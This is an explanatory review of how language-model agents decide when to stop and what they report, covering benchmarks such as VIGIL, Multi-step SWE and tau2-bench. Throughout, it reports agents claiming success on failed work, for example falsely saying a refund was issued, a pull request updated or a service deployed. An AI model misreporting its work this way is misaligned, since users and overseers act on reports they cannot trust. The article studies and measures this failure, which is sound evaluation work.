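# Overreporting and underreporting: why language-model agents claim success on failed work or fail to stop when the work is done

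## What does an agent decide when it ends a task?

A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to carry out a task. A user might ask it to repair a program, change a flight or tidy a spreadsheet, and the agent runs commands, clicks buttons and calls other software until it stops. Usually nobody tells the agent that the work is finished, so it has to judge that from what it has observed and then report the task's status to the user.

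Agents make two opposite mistakes in deciding when to end a run, which is one attempt at a task, from the instruction to the stop. Overreporting is a tendency to end runs with a report whether or not the task is done, and it is most harmful when the agent falsely claims success. Underreporting is a tendency to keep going without stopping or reporting after the task is done. Both terms describe behavior over many runs, so one mistaken report is not enough to show either.

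### The agent loop

A model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, returns their results and determines when a run ends. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder, or a message to the user. After a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat for hundreds of calls. The loop ends when the model writes a message without a tool call, and control returns to the user.

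Anthropic's documentation for its agent toolkit, *How the agent loop works*, gives an example in which a user asks the agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests, and three fail. It reads the program file and the test file, edits the program, and runs the tests again. All three pass. The agent then writes one sentence saying that it fixed the bug and the tests pass. That message contains no tool call, and the run ends.

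That sentence is the final report, the message or action with which the agent ends a run and states the outcome. In both products, the same message both reports the outcome and ends the run, because any message without a tool call ends the loop, whatever it contains. Bolin points out that it may be a question to the user. An agent that says it will run the tests next, but attaches no call to run them, has also ended its run.

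Other harnesses have an explicit action for ending a task. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 25 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, gives agents a function named "done". The agent ends the run by calling this function with a written account and a yes-or-no claim of success.

### Three ways a run can end

A run can end because the agent stops and reports, because the budget runs out, or because the harness stops it for some other reason. Only the first reliably leaves the user with a final report.

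A step budget is the number of steps after which the harness ends the run. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested agents in simulated houses, allowing 5 steps for clicking on a visible object and 40 for tasks with an obstacle in the way. Anthropic's toolkit can cap turns or spending, but it sets neither cap by default, so an agent that fails to stop by itself can run for a long time. With a cap of two turns, the test-fixing run above would have ended after the agent read the files but before it changed anything. Anthropic notes that a run that hits the cap ends with no final response, and the developer gets an error code instead.

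A run can also end because the connection to the model fails or somebody cancels the request. Chen and colleagues also end a run when the agent has issued too many invalid actions. In Strands Agents, another toolkit, content filters and guardrail policies can cut off the model's output.

The labels on these endings can mislead. Anthropic's toolkit labels a run "success" if the loop ended normally and gives the other endings error labels. The basic loop doesn't check the work, although developers can add their own check that runs when the agent finishes. Without such a check, a developer who takes "success" to mean that the task is done is relying on the agent's claim.

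### Whether to stop, and what to say

Stopping and reporting are separate decisions, though an agent often does both in one message. It can get one right and the other wrong.

In one episode of Chen and colleagues' test, the agent had to say whether a microwave was open or closed. It was closed and in view from the start. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao-Seed-1.8 both ended the run after two steps, which was a sensible time to stop. Gemini correctly reported "closed", but Doubao reported "open". A benchmark that recorded only when each agent stopped could not have distinguished the two runs.

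Conversely, an agent can stop without indicating whether it judged the task done. In AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday chores in email, shopping and payment apps, an agent ends a task by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined four agent designs running on older models such as GPT-4o and found that two always wrote "success" when they finished. Advani excluded those two from the analysis because their "success" showed only that the agent had stopped.

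Catalogues of agent failures often cover when an agent stops but not what it reports about its work. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses "premature termination" for an agent that stops before the task is complete and "termination miss" for one that continues past completion. These terms are useful, but "premature termination" covers both an agent that admits it quit early and one that quits early but claims to have finished, which are very different outcomes for the user.

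An agent is right to stop on a failed task if it admits the failure and has no way forward, for example because the website is down or the file does not exist. Lyu and colleagues told their agents to call "done" when the task was complete or when they could not proceed, and counted a truthful admission of failure as a correct claim. But an agent that admits to giving up on an easy task after two steps has still made a bad decision to stop, even though its report is honest.

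### Six outcomes

Sorting runs properly requires knowing what actually happened as well as what the agent claimed. A verifier checks the outcome without relying on what the agent says, for instance by inspecting the database or the final position of the objects on the table. Combining the verifier's result with the agent's report gives six cases.

| | Agent claims success | Agent reports failure | No report |
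|---|---|---|---|
| **Task done** | Verified success | Underclaim | Missed stop |
| **Task not done** | False success | Honest failure | Unreported failure |

Lyu and colleagues publish their results in nearly this form, with "overclaim" as their word for false success.

Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel a hotel booking for Friday and to leave the flight alone. The verifier is the hotel's own reservation system, and the six cells look like this:

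- Verified success: the agent opens the booking, cancels it, confirms, sees the status change, and tells the user that the room is cancelled.
- Underclaim: the cancellation goes through, but the website times out and shows an error page. The agent takes the error at face value and reports that it could not cancel.
- Missed stop: the cancellation goes through and the agent keeps going. It reopens the booking, looks through the user's other trips, perhaps starts on the flight, and is still clicking when the budget runs out.
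- False success: the agent presses "cancel", the site asks for confirmation, and the agent never gives it. It tells the user that the room is cancelled and the refund is on its way.
- Honest failure: the hotel takes cancellations for this rate only by telephone. The agent explains this, gives the number and stops.
- Unreported failure: the agent is still hunting for the booking reference when the budget runs out.

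*Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of agents that operate desktop programs for blind users, describes an agent asked to save a Word document as a PDF. It found the export menu and chose PDF, but did not click the final Save button. Reporting completion at that point would be a false success, and recent models still make similar mistakes. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), Gemini 4 and a DeepSeek model each had to sit down on a couch in a simulation. Each issued the command to sit, declared itself seated and stopped, Gemini after 44 rounds and DeepSeek after 70. Both had apparently assumed that the command had worked, but the hidden verifier failed them.

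Overreporting is dangerous because it leads to false success, where the agent claims to have completed a task it failed. An overreporting agent may also produce honest failures by quitting workable tasks too soon and saying so, but then the user at least knows the task isn't done. Underreporting leads to missed stops, where the agent continues after finishing the task. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that switches on a lamp, as asked, and then keeps walking around the house because it has not recognised that the task is complete.

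Despite its name, an underclaim is different from underreporting. In the hotel example, the agent that underclaims has stopped and reported, but it misread the result, and a second look at the booking page would have corrected the error. The agent that misses its stop may have the correct status on the screen and still not act on it. Lyu and colleagues also list runs without a claim separately from wrong claims, because when the budget cuts off a run, the agent's final judgment is unknown.

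Unreported failure by itself is neither overreporting nor underreporting. An agent still working on an unfinished task when the budget expires may have been right to keep trying, or it may have been repeating earlier steps without reason. Bi and colleagues classify such repetition separately as "step loop", and it can happen as easily before the task is done as after.

An agent can avoid either error without any judgment. One that claims success at the end of every run never misses a stop, but every task it fails becomes a false success. Another that never reports will make no false claims, yet it misses the stop on every task it completes. An evaluator who checked for only one error would give one of these agents a perfect score, so the rates for finished and unfinished tasks need to be reported together.

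A few runs don't fit neatly into the table. An agent may end with a question, such as whether it should go ahead with the cancellation. Advani counts this as honest failure, along with handing the customer to a human, which seems reasonable because the user can tell that the task is not done. An agent may also stop without giving a verdict. Lyu and colleagues record one run in which Claude Sonnet 5 called "done" and left the success claim blank. A harder case is an agent that completes the task, keeps going and undoes it. If the verifier checks only the final state, as it does for 21 of the 25 robot tasks, the run counts as not done, which hides the underreporting that caused the failure. For the other four tasks, the required event only has to happen at some point during the run.

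### Who bears the cost

A false report of success harms the person who believes it. In Advani's example, an airline agent tells a customer that a $686 refund has gone to their card when the database has no record of it. A crash or a refusal would have prompted the customer to try again. Because the customer thinks the matter is settled, the order stays open, the refund never arrives, and nobody notices until the damage has built up. In the hotel example, the user finds out from a card statement after the deadline for free cancellation has passed. The harm can also spread, because other people and programs act on the report. For example, a manager who is told that the tests pass may release the software.

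An honest report of failure does little harm by comparison. The user has to make a phone call, but knows this and still has time to do it. With an underclaim, the user makes that call unnecessarily because the room is already cancelled. Underclaims could do more harm in other tasks, since a user who is wrongly told that a payment failed may well pay twice.

An agent that keeps working after it has finished a task runs up charges for the extra steps and can make changes that nobody asked for. *Are We There Yet?* describes an agent that had to add a sheet to an Excel workbook. It added the sheet but failed to signal that it was done and kept pressing the new-sheet button, leaving a blind user to find and delete the extra sheets. The same failure could do more harm if the agent had access to bookings or bank accounts. Each further action could also spoil the finished work.

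The missing report causes problems even when the agent does no damage. The harness returns an error instead of an answer, so the user learns that the run hit a limit but not that the room is already cancelled. Somebody then has to check by hand, or start the agent again on a task that is already done. Repeating a hotel cancellation is probably harmless, but repeating a rent transfer could pay it twice. Still, the error at least shows the user that something needs checking, which a false success does not.

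## How can the two errors be measured separately?

Many benchmarks give an agent a single success rate, which can't show which of the two errors it makes. Some count a run as a success only if the agent finishes the task and correctly says so. A missed stop, a false claim of success and an honestly reported failure then all score zero. Others check only the final state of the environment, so a missed stop gets full credit even though the agent never reported that the task was done.

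Robot navigation researchers met part of this problem years ago. In their standard task, an agent follows written directions through a building and has to stop near the destination. *Mind the Gap* (2023) uses both the success rate, which is the share of runs in which the agent stops within 3 meters of the destination, and the oracle success rate, which is the share in which it comes within 3 meters at any point, even if it then walks on. If an agent's oracle success rate is much higher than its success rate, it can find the destination but often fails to stop there.

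The two measures still matter for current models. *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?* (Dai, Wu and Zhu, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 routes with a limit of 100 steps. The agent came within 3 meters of the destination on 31 routes and ended within that distance on 26, a success rate of 52%. On eight of those 26, it never made a stop that the harness accepted and ran out of steps instead. In one case it was 0.68 meters from the goal and its last decision was to move forward. If only accepted stops counted, the success rate would be 36%.

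These navigation measures cover the decision to stop but not what the agent says about its work.

### How VIGIL works

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen et al., May 2026) presents VIGIL, a benchmark that measures both stopping and reporting. It has 1,000 episodes, divided into eight families of 125. Each episode sets one task from a fixed starting point in a simulated house. The microwave test described earlier is one of these episodes.

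| Task family | What the agent has to do | Step budget |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel grounding | Click on a visible object | 5 |
| Distance approach | Get within 1.5 meters of a visible object | 12 |
| View search | Find an object that is out of view | 20 |
| State verification | Say whether an object is on or off, or open or closed | 5 |
| Approach and interact | Go to a visible object and operate it or pick it up | 25 |
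| Search and interact | Find an object that is out of view, then operate it or pick it up | 35 |
| Sequential manipulation | Carry out several actions in order, such as opening a container and taking something out | 30 |
| Constraint resolving | Deal with an obstacle, then carry out the action | 40 |

At each step the agent receives a single camera image from its own viewpoint and a text record of its last 20 turns. It gets no map or depth readings. It also gets no signal that an action worked, so after pressing a lamp switch it has to check the next image to see whether the lamp is on. A success signal would make part of this judgment for the agent, so the benchmark would be a weaker test of whether the agent can recognize a finished task.

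The agent can move, look up or down, act on a point in the image, or report. It can end the episode only by reporting. The report contains a status and a short justification. For most tasks, the correct status is "success" if the task is done and "fail" if it isn't, although the scorer also accepts "unsafe" or "invalid" in place of "fail". In state verification, the agent has to name the state, for example "closed".

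A program then compares the agent's reported status with the simulator's hidden record of the house. The comparison follows fixed rules, so it needs no second language model to interpret the agent's answer. If the budget runs out before the agent reports, the program records that there was no report.

### The measures

Chen and colleagues calculate two success rates from the same runs. W is the share of episodes in which the task is done, whatever the agent reports. B is the share in which the task is done and the agent reports it correctly. W minus B is the share in which the agent did the work but didn't report it correctly.

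W means something slightly different in two of the families. In view search, W requires only that the object come into view at some point. In state verification, the agent doesn't need to change anything in the house, so W requires only that it can see the object, and the whole task is to report the object's state. Claude Sonnet 4 had the object in view at the end of 73.6% of these episodes but named its state correctly in only 45.6%.

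The gap between W and B combines missed stops with wrong reports on finished tasks. Two further rates help to separate them:

- The false-report rate is the share of all episodes in which the agent's status contradicts the hidden record.
- The no-report rate is the share of all episodes in which the budget runs out without a report.

Each rate covers more than one of the six outcomes. The no-report rate combines missed stops with unreported failures, and the false-report rate combines false successes with underclaims and wrong answers in state verification. For example, GPT-5.4 made 540 false reports in 1,000 episodes, but only 302 of them claimed success on an unfinished task.

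Benchmarks also use different denominators, so their rates aren't directly comparable. VIGIL's false-report rate is a share of all episodes, so an agent that finishes more tasks has fewer chances to make a false claim of success. Lyu and colleagues' overclaim rate is instead the share of failed attempts that the agent reports as successes.

### Two agents that do the same amount of work

Comparing ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 with InternVL3.5-38B, an open-weight model, shows most clearly why the measures should be kept separate. Doubao finished the task in 40.4% of episodes and InternVL in 39.9%, so they were about equally good at the work itself. But their B scores were 37.1% and 17.4%, so anyone who saw only B would conclude that Doubao was twice as capable.

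Almost all of the difference between Doubao and InternVL comes from missed stops. Doubao finished 404 tasks, reported 371 correctly and 16 incorrectly, and failed to report 17. InternVL finished 399, reported 174 correctly and 24 incorrectly, and failed to report 201.

To measure how much missing reports lowered scores, Chen and colleagues rescored the saved runs of the ten models they examined most closely as if every run had ended with "success". InternVL's score rose from 17.4% to 29.1%, and the score of Qwen3-VL-32B, another open-weight model, rose from 18.9% to 28.9%. The other eight models lost points, partly because "success" is never the right answer in state verification. InternVL would have scored about 20% by choosing randomly between the two possible answers at the end of each run, which is more than it scored with its own reports.

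The rescoring shows that InternVL often had the house in the right state when the budget ran out and lost credit only because it hadn't reported that the task was done. It doesn't show that InternVL would have done better if told to report more often, because it changes only the report on a run that has already happened. An agent readier to report might also have stopped before finishing some of those tasks.

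### Why a small gap can mislead

An agent can have a small gap between W and B and still report unreliably. Claude Sonnet 4 has a W of 25.2% and a B of 21.1%, but it made a false report in 69.9% of all episodes. The gap does fit what happened in the runs of InternVL, where it is 22.5 points, and Doubao, where it is 3.3.

The gap is small because it counts only finished tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 finished 252 tasks and reported 211 of them correctly, so it lost credit on 41. On the 748 tasks it didn't finish, it sent 686 reports, nearly all of them false. These reports don't affect the gap because an unfinished task adds nothing to W or B.

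An agent can therefore have a small gap because it completes few tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 finished none of the search-and-interact tasks, so its gap on that family was zero regardless of what it reported. Chen and colleagues note that the gap is generally smaller on the harder families, because agents finish too few of those tasks for missed stops to show up.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap is small because it rarely failed to stop after finishing a task. It finished 57.7% of the tasks and got credit for 56.4%, so it had many more chances to make this error than a model that finishes few tasks. Its false-report rate was 24.6%, which is still high but about a third of Claude Sonnet 4's.

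### Separate rates for finished and unfinished tasks

A better approach is to split the episodes by whether the task was done and calculate an error rate for each group. The overreporting rate is the share of unfinished tasks that the agent reported as done, and the underreporting rate is the share of finished tasks that it never reported as done. Chen and colleagues' results for six of the models are below, in percent.

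| Model | Task done (W) | Done and correctly reported (B) | Report when the task is not done | No report when the task is done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7 | 56.4 | 57.4 | 0.7 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4 | 37.1 | 61.1 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2 | 24.7 | 85.7 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2 | 21.1 | 91.7 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.2 | 18.9 | 42.1 | 42.3 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9 | 17.4 | 14.1 | 50.4 |

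GPT-5.4 and InternVL make opposite errors, though their B scores are only about seven points apart. GPT-5.4 almost never missed a stop, but it also ended most of its unfinished tasks with a report. InternVL seldom reported on an unfinished task and missed half of its stops.

The two rates also help distinguish how readily an agent reports from how well it can tell whether the task is done. Claude Sonnet 4 reported on 94.0% of finished tasks and 91.7% of unfinished ones, so its reporting barely separated the two. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed better discrimination, reporting on 99.3% of finished tasks and 57.4% of unfinished ones.

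An agent can discriminate reasonably well between finished and unfinished tasks and still report success too rarely. InternVL reported success on 49.6% of finished tasks and 14.1% of unfinished ones, a difference of about 35 points. Doubao's difference is also about 35 points, but it reported success far more often in both groups. A plausible explanation is that the two models recognize finished tasks about equally well, but InternVL has a higher reporting threshold, so it has to be surer that a task is done before it reports success. The comparison is rough because the models didn't finish the same tasks, and an agent might also fail to report for reasons unrelated to how sure it is.

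The rate for unfinished tasks counts every report, including honest reports of failure, so GPT-5.4's 85.7% is not the chance that it made a false claim about an unfinished task.

The other published figures allow an estimate of the number of honest failures. GPT-5.4 sent a report in 89.5% of all episodes. Subtracting the 54.0% with a false report and the 24.7% with a correct report of a finished task leaves 10.8%, or about 108 honest failures. It sent about 607 reports on unfinished tasks, so it reported failure in roughly one of every six. The same calculation gives Claude Sonnet 4 about 13 honest failures in 686 reports, or one in 53. GPT-5.4 therefore reported failure considerably more often when a task was unfinished, although the two models look much alike in the table.

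### How far the VIGIL results reach

All of these figures come from one simulator, AI2-THOR. Chen and colleagues say they have not established whether the results carry over to more realistic simulators, physical robots or other ways of controlling an agent. An agent that repairs software can run the tests and read the output, which is much clearer evidence than a camera image, so there is little reason to expect the same rates from it.

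The compulsory report may also create some of the errors it measures. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it could expose failures that a plain stop button would hide. In an extreme case, RoboBrain2.5-4B, a model built for robots, had the object in view in 94.4% of the state-verification episodes but scored zero on all of them. It answered only "success" or "fail" instead of using labels such as "open". That result shows a failure to follow the format and reveals little about whether the model could see the microwave door.

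GPT-5.4 may have had a similar problem. On the approach-and-interact tasks, it did the work in 10.4% of episodes but got credit in only 0.8%, even though it almost always reported. It may have reported a fridge it had just opened as "open", when the scorer accepts only "success". If so, some of the reports scored as false described the outcome accurately but used the wrong label.

Chance variation is a smaller worry, at least for the open-weight models. Chen and colleagues ran 20 open-weight configurations twice, and for 19 of them B stayed within one point of the two-run average. InternVL's no-report rate was about 66% both times. They ran the closed models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4, only once.

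A bigger limit is the age of the models. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, and newer models have replaced both it and GPT-5.4. The results still show that an agent can make one error without the other, but they are a poor guide to how often current agents make either one.

Dai and colleagues' navigation runs allow a similar calculation for GPT-6 Astra. It made an accepted stop on 3 of the 24 routes where it ended too far from the goal (13%), and made no accepted stop on 8 of the 26 where it ended close enough (31%). This looks more like InternVL's pattern than GPT-5.4's. But the harness checked every request to stop before accepting it, so it may have blocked some stops that the model requested. The counts are also very small, and one of the three stops made too far away was 3.04 meters from the goal, when the limit was 3 meters.

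*SCOPER* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of newer models, with 870 simulated household tasks. A run succeeds only if the agent has stopped and the house is in the required state. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 42.1% of runs when it could pick out objects by name. Of its failed runs, 30% ended because it stopped too soon, and the rest used up the budget. Stopping when the goal was first met would have raised its success rate by up to 11.7 percentage points.

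These measures are closer to the ones in navigation than to VIGIL's, because Wei and colleagues score the state of the house rather than the agent's claim. The benchmark can show when agents stop too early or too late, but it can't be used to count false successes, because an agent that stops early may think it has finished or may have given up.

VIGIL and Wei and colleagues' test both include InternVL3.5-38B, so its results can be compared directly. The model ended only 28.3% of its runs with a report in VIGIL, but stopped by itself in about 57% of runs in Wei and colleagues' test, counting both successes and premature stops. The tasks, budgets and tools all differ, so it isn't clear what caused the difference. A model that looks like a severe underreporter in one harness may stop much more readily in another, so it would be a mistake to treat either rate as a fixed property of the model.

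### How earlier taxonomies counted these failures

Before benchmarks like VIGIL, most of the evidence came from people or language models reading records of failed runs and sorting the failures into types. Cemri, Pan and colleagues built the best-known scheme, MAST, for systems in which several agents work together (*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, 2025). They applied it to 1,642 recorded runs, mostly with models from the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. "Unaware of termination conditions" made up 12.4% of the failures and "premature termination" 6.2%.

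Not knowing when to stop was about twice as common as stopping too early in those systems. But these figures are shares of the failures the researchers found, so they don't measure how likely an agent is to keep going after it finishes a task. An agent can also be unaware of when to stop while its work is unfinished.

*DIG to Heal* (2026), another study of agents working in groups, defines both errors. Early termination means the system submits its result while some work is still waiting for an agent to pick it up. Missing termination means the agents have picked up all the work but none of them submits a result within a reasonable time. A computer can check for both using only the record of messages. However, it only checks whether an agent picked up each piece of work, so a group that handled every message but got the answer wrong would pass.

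Bi and colleagues also check for the two errors separately, but they count a "termination miss" only when an agent gives its final answer and then carries on. Their definition excludes an agent that completes its task by switching on a lamp, then keeps walking around the house without giving a final answer. This kind of missed stop is common in VIGIL.

*Are We There Yet?* combines both errors in one category, "termination failures", which includes agents that stopped too early, continued without changing anything or repeated the same action. These failures account for 410 of the 2,148 attempts in which an agent completed part of the task, or 19.1%. Readers can't tell from the combined figure whether the agents stopped too soon more often than they carried on too long.

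## How often do agents claim success on failed work?

Recent agents still claim success on much of the work they fail. In a November 2026 test of nine models on long coding jobs, agents reported about half of their failed jobs as complete and mentioned no problems. Other tests have found rates from 3% to 79% of failed runs, depending on the model and the type of task.

Some of this variation arises because researchers use different denominators. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, fails 10 of them and claims success on all 100. It made a false claim on 100% of its failed runs, but only 10% of its success claims are false. The first rate measures how often the agent claims success when it fails. A user who has only the agent's report of success needs the second rate, which is the chance that the report is wrong.

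### Long coding jobs

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models on 69 software projects, each a chain of 5 to 15 jobs. In one project, the agent writes an interpreter for the programming language Lua and then upgrades it through four later versions. Each job has its own instruction and a time limit of two to four hours, and the agent starts from the code it left after the previous job. Once the agent stops, a hidden verifier tests the program.

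Zeng and colleagues sampled 2,157 final reports, taking 140 to 143 from failed jobs and 91 to 100 from passed jobs for each model. Claude Opus 5.5 read the agent's last messages and classified what the agent had claimed about its work. It was not shown which model had written the messages or whether the job had passed. A second labelling of 209 jobs agreed with the original in 94.5% of comparisons. Advani found that language models are poor at spotting false successes in a transcript, but Opus 5.5 only had to classify the agent's claim, and the verifier determined whether the claim was true.

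The failed jobs ended in four ways:

- In 52%, the agent reported the job complete and named no problem.
- In 26%, it named a failing check or missing feature and stopped anyway.
- In 3%, it gave the time budget as a reason for stopping.
- In 19%, it sent no final report.

The 52% are false successes. The 26% are honest failures, but those agents had a median of 66 minutes left when they stopped, so some may have given up too soon.

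Few agents failed because they ran out of time, as only 12% of failed jobs came within five minutes of the limit. For six of the nine models, the median failed job used 24% to 37% of its time, leaving 77 to 93 minutes, but Qwen 3.8 Max and MiMo 2.6 Pro often used all of theirs. Failed jobs took about as long as passed ones, so a user couldn't have spotted a false success from how quickly the agent finished.

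Among jobs that the agent reported complete without naming any problem, Zeng and colleagues found that the verifier failed 26% for Claude Opus 5.5, 38% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 82% for Grok 4.7. It doesn't follow that Grok 4.7 claimed success on 82% of its failed jobs.

| Model | Share of all jobs that failed | Share of jobs reported complete that failed | Share of failed jobs where the agent named a problem |
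|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% | 26% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 38% | 52% |
| Grok 4.7 | 86% | 82% | At most 37% |
| All nine models | 65% | 57% | 26% |

Grok 4.7 fails almost as often on the jobs it reports complete as on all its jobs, so a user learns almost nothing from its completion reports. Opus 5.5's reports are more useful, but 26% of the jobs it reports complete have still failed, compared with 43% of all its jobs.

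The table also gives an upper limit on how often the two Claude models claimed success on failed jobs. Opus 5.5 named a problem in 68% of its failed jobs, so it claimed success on at most 32%. For Fable 5.1 the limit is 48%. The true rates may be lower because some of the remaining jobs may have had no final report.

The nine models together said the work was complete and named no problem on 73% of passed jobs and 52% of failed jobs, so these reports only weakly distinguished passed jobs from failed ones. The rates for individual models imply that Opus 5.5 did better, making such reports about half as often on failed jobs as on passed ones, while Grok 4.7 made them about three-quarters as often.

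Some of these false successes may be less serious than they sound because the verifiers are strict. A single failed check fails the whole job, and most verifiers also retest the results of earlier jobs, so an agent could do the new work correctly and still fail because of an old defect. Agents passed 70.2% of the jobs that followed a pass but only 14.1% of those that followed a failure.

About a fifth of the jobs also ask the agent to make existing code faster, and the agent passes only if its code beats a reference solution. In 88.2% of the failures on these jobs, the code gave the right output but wasn't fast enough. An agent that reported faster code with unchanged output may have been telling the truth, even though the verifier failed the job.

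### Robots that must answer yes or no

Lyu and colleagues don't need to interpret the wording of a final report, because their robot agents end a run by giving a yes-or-no claim of success. Their September 2026 results cover nine combinations of model and harness, with three attempts at each of 25 tasks. The three most successful combinations produced these counts:

| Outcome | GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI | Claude Opus 5 in the reference harness | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code |
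|---|---|---|---|
| **Failed attempts** | **20** | **38** | **41** |
| False success | 3 | 13 | 11 |
| Honest failure | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| No claim | 3 | 11 | 18 |
| **Successful attempts** | **55** | **37** | **34** |
| Correct claim of success | 54 | 36 | 30 |
| Underclaim | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No claim | 0 | 1 | 3 |

GPT-6 Astra claimed success on three of its 20 failed attempts (15%), and Opus 5 did so on 34% of its failed attempts in the reference harness, which Lyu and colleagues built for the benchmark. Astra's lower rate is only weak evidence that it is more reliable, because with 20 failed attempts its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Astra also ran in its own harness, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the model from that of the software around it.

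Opus 5's rate of false success claims was lower in Claude Code, at 27%, but this may be because more of its failed attempts there hit a limit on tool calls or simulated time before it could make a claim. Among failed attempts with a claim, Opus 5 falsely claimed success on 13 of 27 in the reference harness and 11 of 23 in Claude Code, or 48% in both. Astra did so on 3 of 17, or 18%.

The other six combinations ended most attempts without a claim, so missing claims matter even more for them. Claude Sonnet 5 made only one false claim of success in 75 attempts, but in 70 of them it made no claim, which is very different from admitting failure. Gemini 3.6 Flash wrongly claimed success in 19 of the 37 attempts where it gave an answer.

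Across all nine combinations, 491 attempts failed. The agents falsely claimed success on 74 of these, reported failure on 72 and made no claim on 345. They therefore claimed success on 15% of all failures, but on 51% of the failures where they made a claim. Underclaims were far rarer, with agents reporting failure on only 2 of the 184 successful attempts and making no claim on another 9.

The instructions state each goal without the verifier's exact tolerances, so an agent may have mistaken a near miss for success. It also had to judge the result from camera images and feedback from the robot.

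### Customer service and the telecom exception

Advani's June 2026 study covers 9,876 customer-service runs by eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The runs come from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer and a program checks the final state of the database. The agents failed 1,730 runs.

Advani sorted those failures by searching the agent's closing message for certain phrases. A message with a phrase such as "has been processed" or "you're all set" counted as a false success, while one with "I cannot" or a transfer to a human counted as an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous. A manual check of 200 runs labelled false success or honest failure agreed with the label in 91.5% of cases.

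| Type of service | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 20% |

Agents made false claims in 36% of failed runs overall. The rate was 47% in airline and retail (601 of 1,288 failed runs) but 3% in telecom (15 of 442).

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also check the state of the system. A plausible explanation is that an agent that wrongly says a fault is fixed soon hears that it isn't and can correct itself. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the database, and the customer has to take its word for the result.

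Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, because tau2-bench has only one domain of this kind. Telecom tasks also involve different work, such as troubleshooting a device, and agents may find it easier to recognize that a device still doesn't work.

The search phrases might also explain some of the gap, since several of them fit a refund or a booking better than a repaired phone connection. They probably don't explain most of it, because the telecom rate would be only about 21% even if every ambiguous telecom run were a false success.

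Differences between models were almost as large. False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The two Claude models were at 30% to 35%, and the Gemini models and GLM-5 at roughly 40% to 50%. These figures combine all three types of service, so a model could have a lower percentage because more of its failures came from telecom.

Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview works through a problem in writing before it answers, but it still made false claims of success. Advani read its reasoning and found that the model often gave reasons why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. This result comes from one model on one benchmark, so it doesn't show that written reasoning causes false claims of success.

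Advani found a similar pattern in older runs from AppWorld, the benchmark of everyday app chores in which agents write "success" or "fail" to a database. Agents wrote "success" in 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs that Advani analyzed, or 75.8%. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

That figure leaves out the two agent designs that always wrote "success" when they finished. It also leaves out runs in which the agent wrote nothing. The two remaining designs had 1,042 such runs, and counting them all as failures would lower the false-success rate to about 49%.

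In both the AppWorld test and Lyu and colleagues' test, an agent's report of failure was much more trustworthy than its claim of success. All 454 AppWorld runs in which the agent wrote "fail" had failed. Lyu and colleagues' newer agents were far more likely to falsely claim success than to report failure on finished work.

### What the false claims get wrong

A yes-or-no verdict on the whole task can hide how much of the agent's report is true. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined reports from real programming sessions and found that false claims often accompanied useful work. The agent had edited the right file or passed some tests, then claimed more than those edits or tests had established.

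The sessions come from SWE-chat, a collection of developers' conversations with coding agents. To see what kinds of false claim agents make, Yang and colleagues looked for cases in which a user had challenged a report and the agent had then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. They classified 339 such claims. Of these, 235, or 69.3%, overstated what the work had achieved, in three main ways:

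- **Unfinished work reported as complete (110 claims).** A user wanted an agent to update a pull request, which is a proposed change waiting for review. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to a different repository from the one the pull request used, so the pull request hadn't changed.
- **Work that fails under a promised condition (71 claims).** An agent raised the default number of search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all the security findings. The page still asked for 100 results at a time and ignored the new default.
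- **A partial check treated as proof (56 claims).** An agent rebuilt a plugin that had been freezing at startup. It tested the plugin with a stand-in for the real program, and the test passed in 19 milliseconds. The agent assured the user that the plugin should now start normally, but it froze again on the user's next attempt.

Two of the 235 claims fall under more than one of these headings. The remaining claims include misreported test results, faulty technical explanations and evidence that was about something else. One agent reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy" when the health check was for the old version, which was still running.

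These proportions describe errors that users noticed and agents admitted. An incomplete feature may be easier to notice than a mistaken technical explanation, so 69.3% is not a reliable estimate of the share of all false claims that overstate success.

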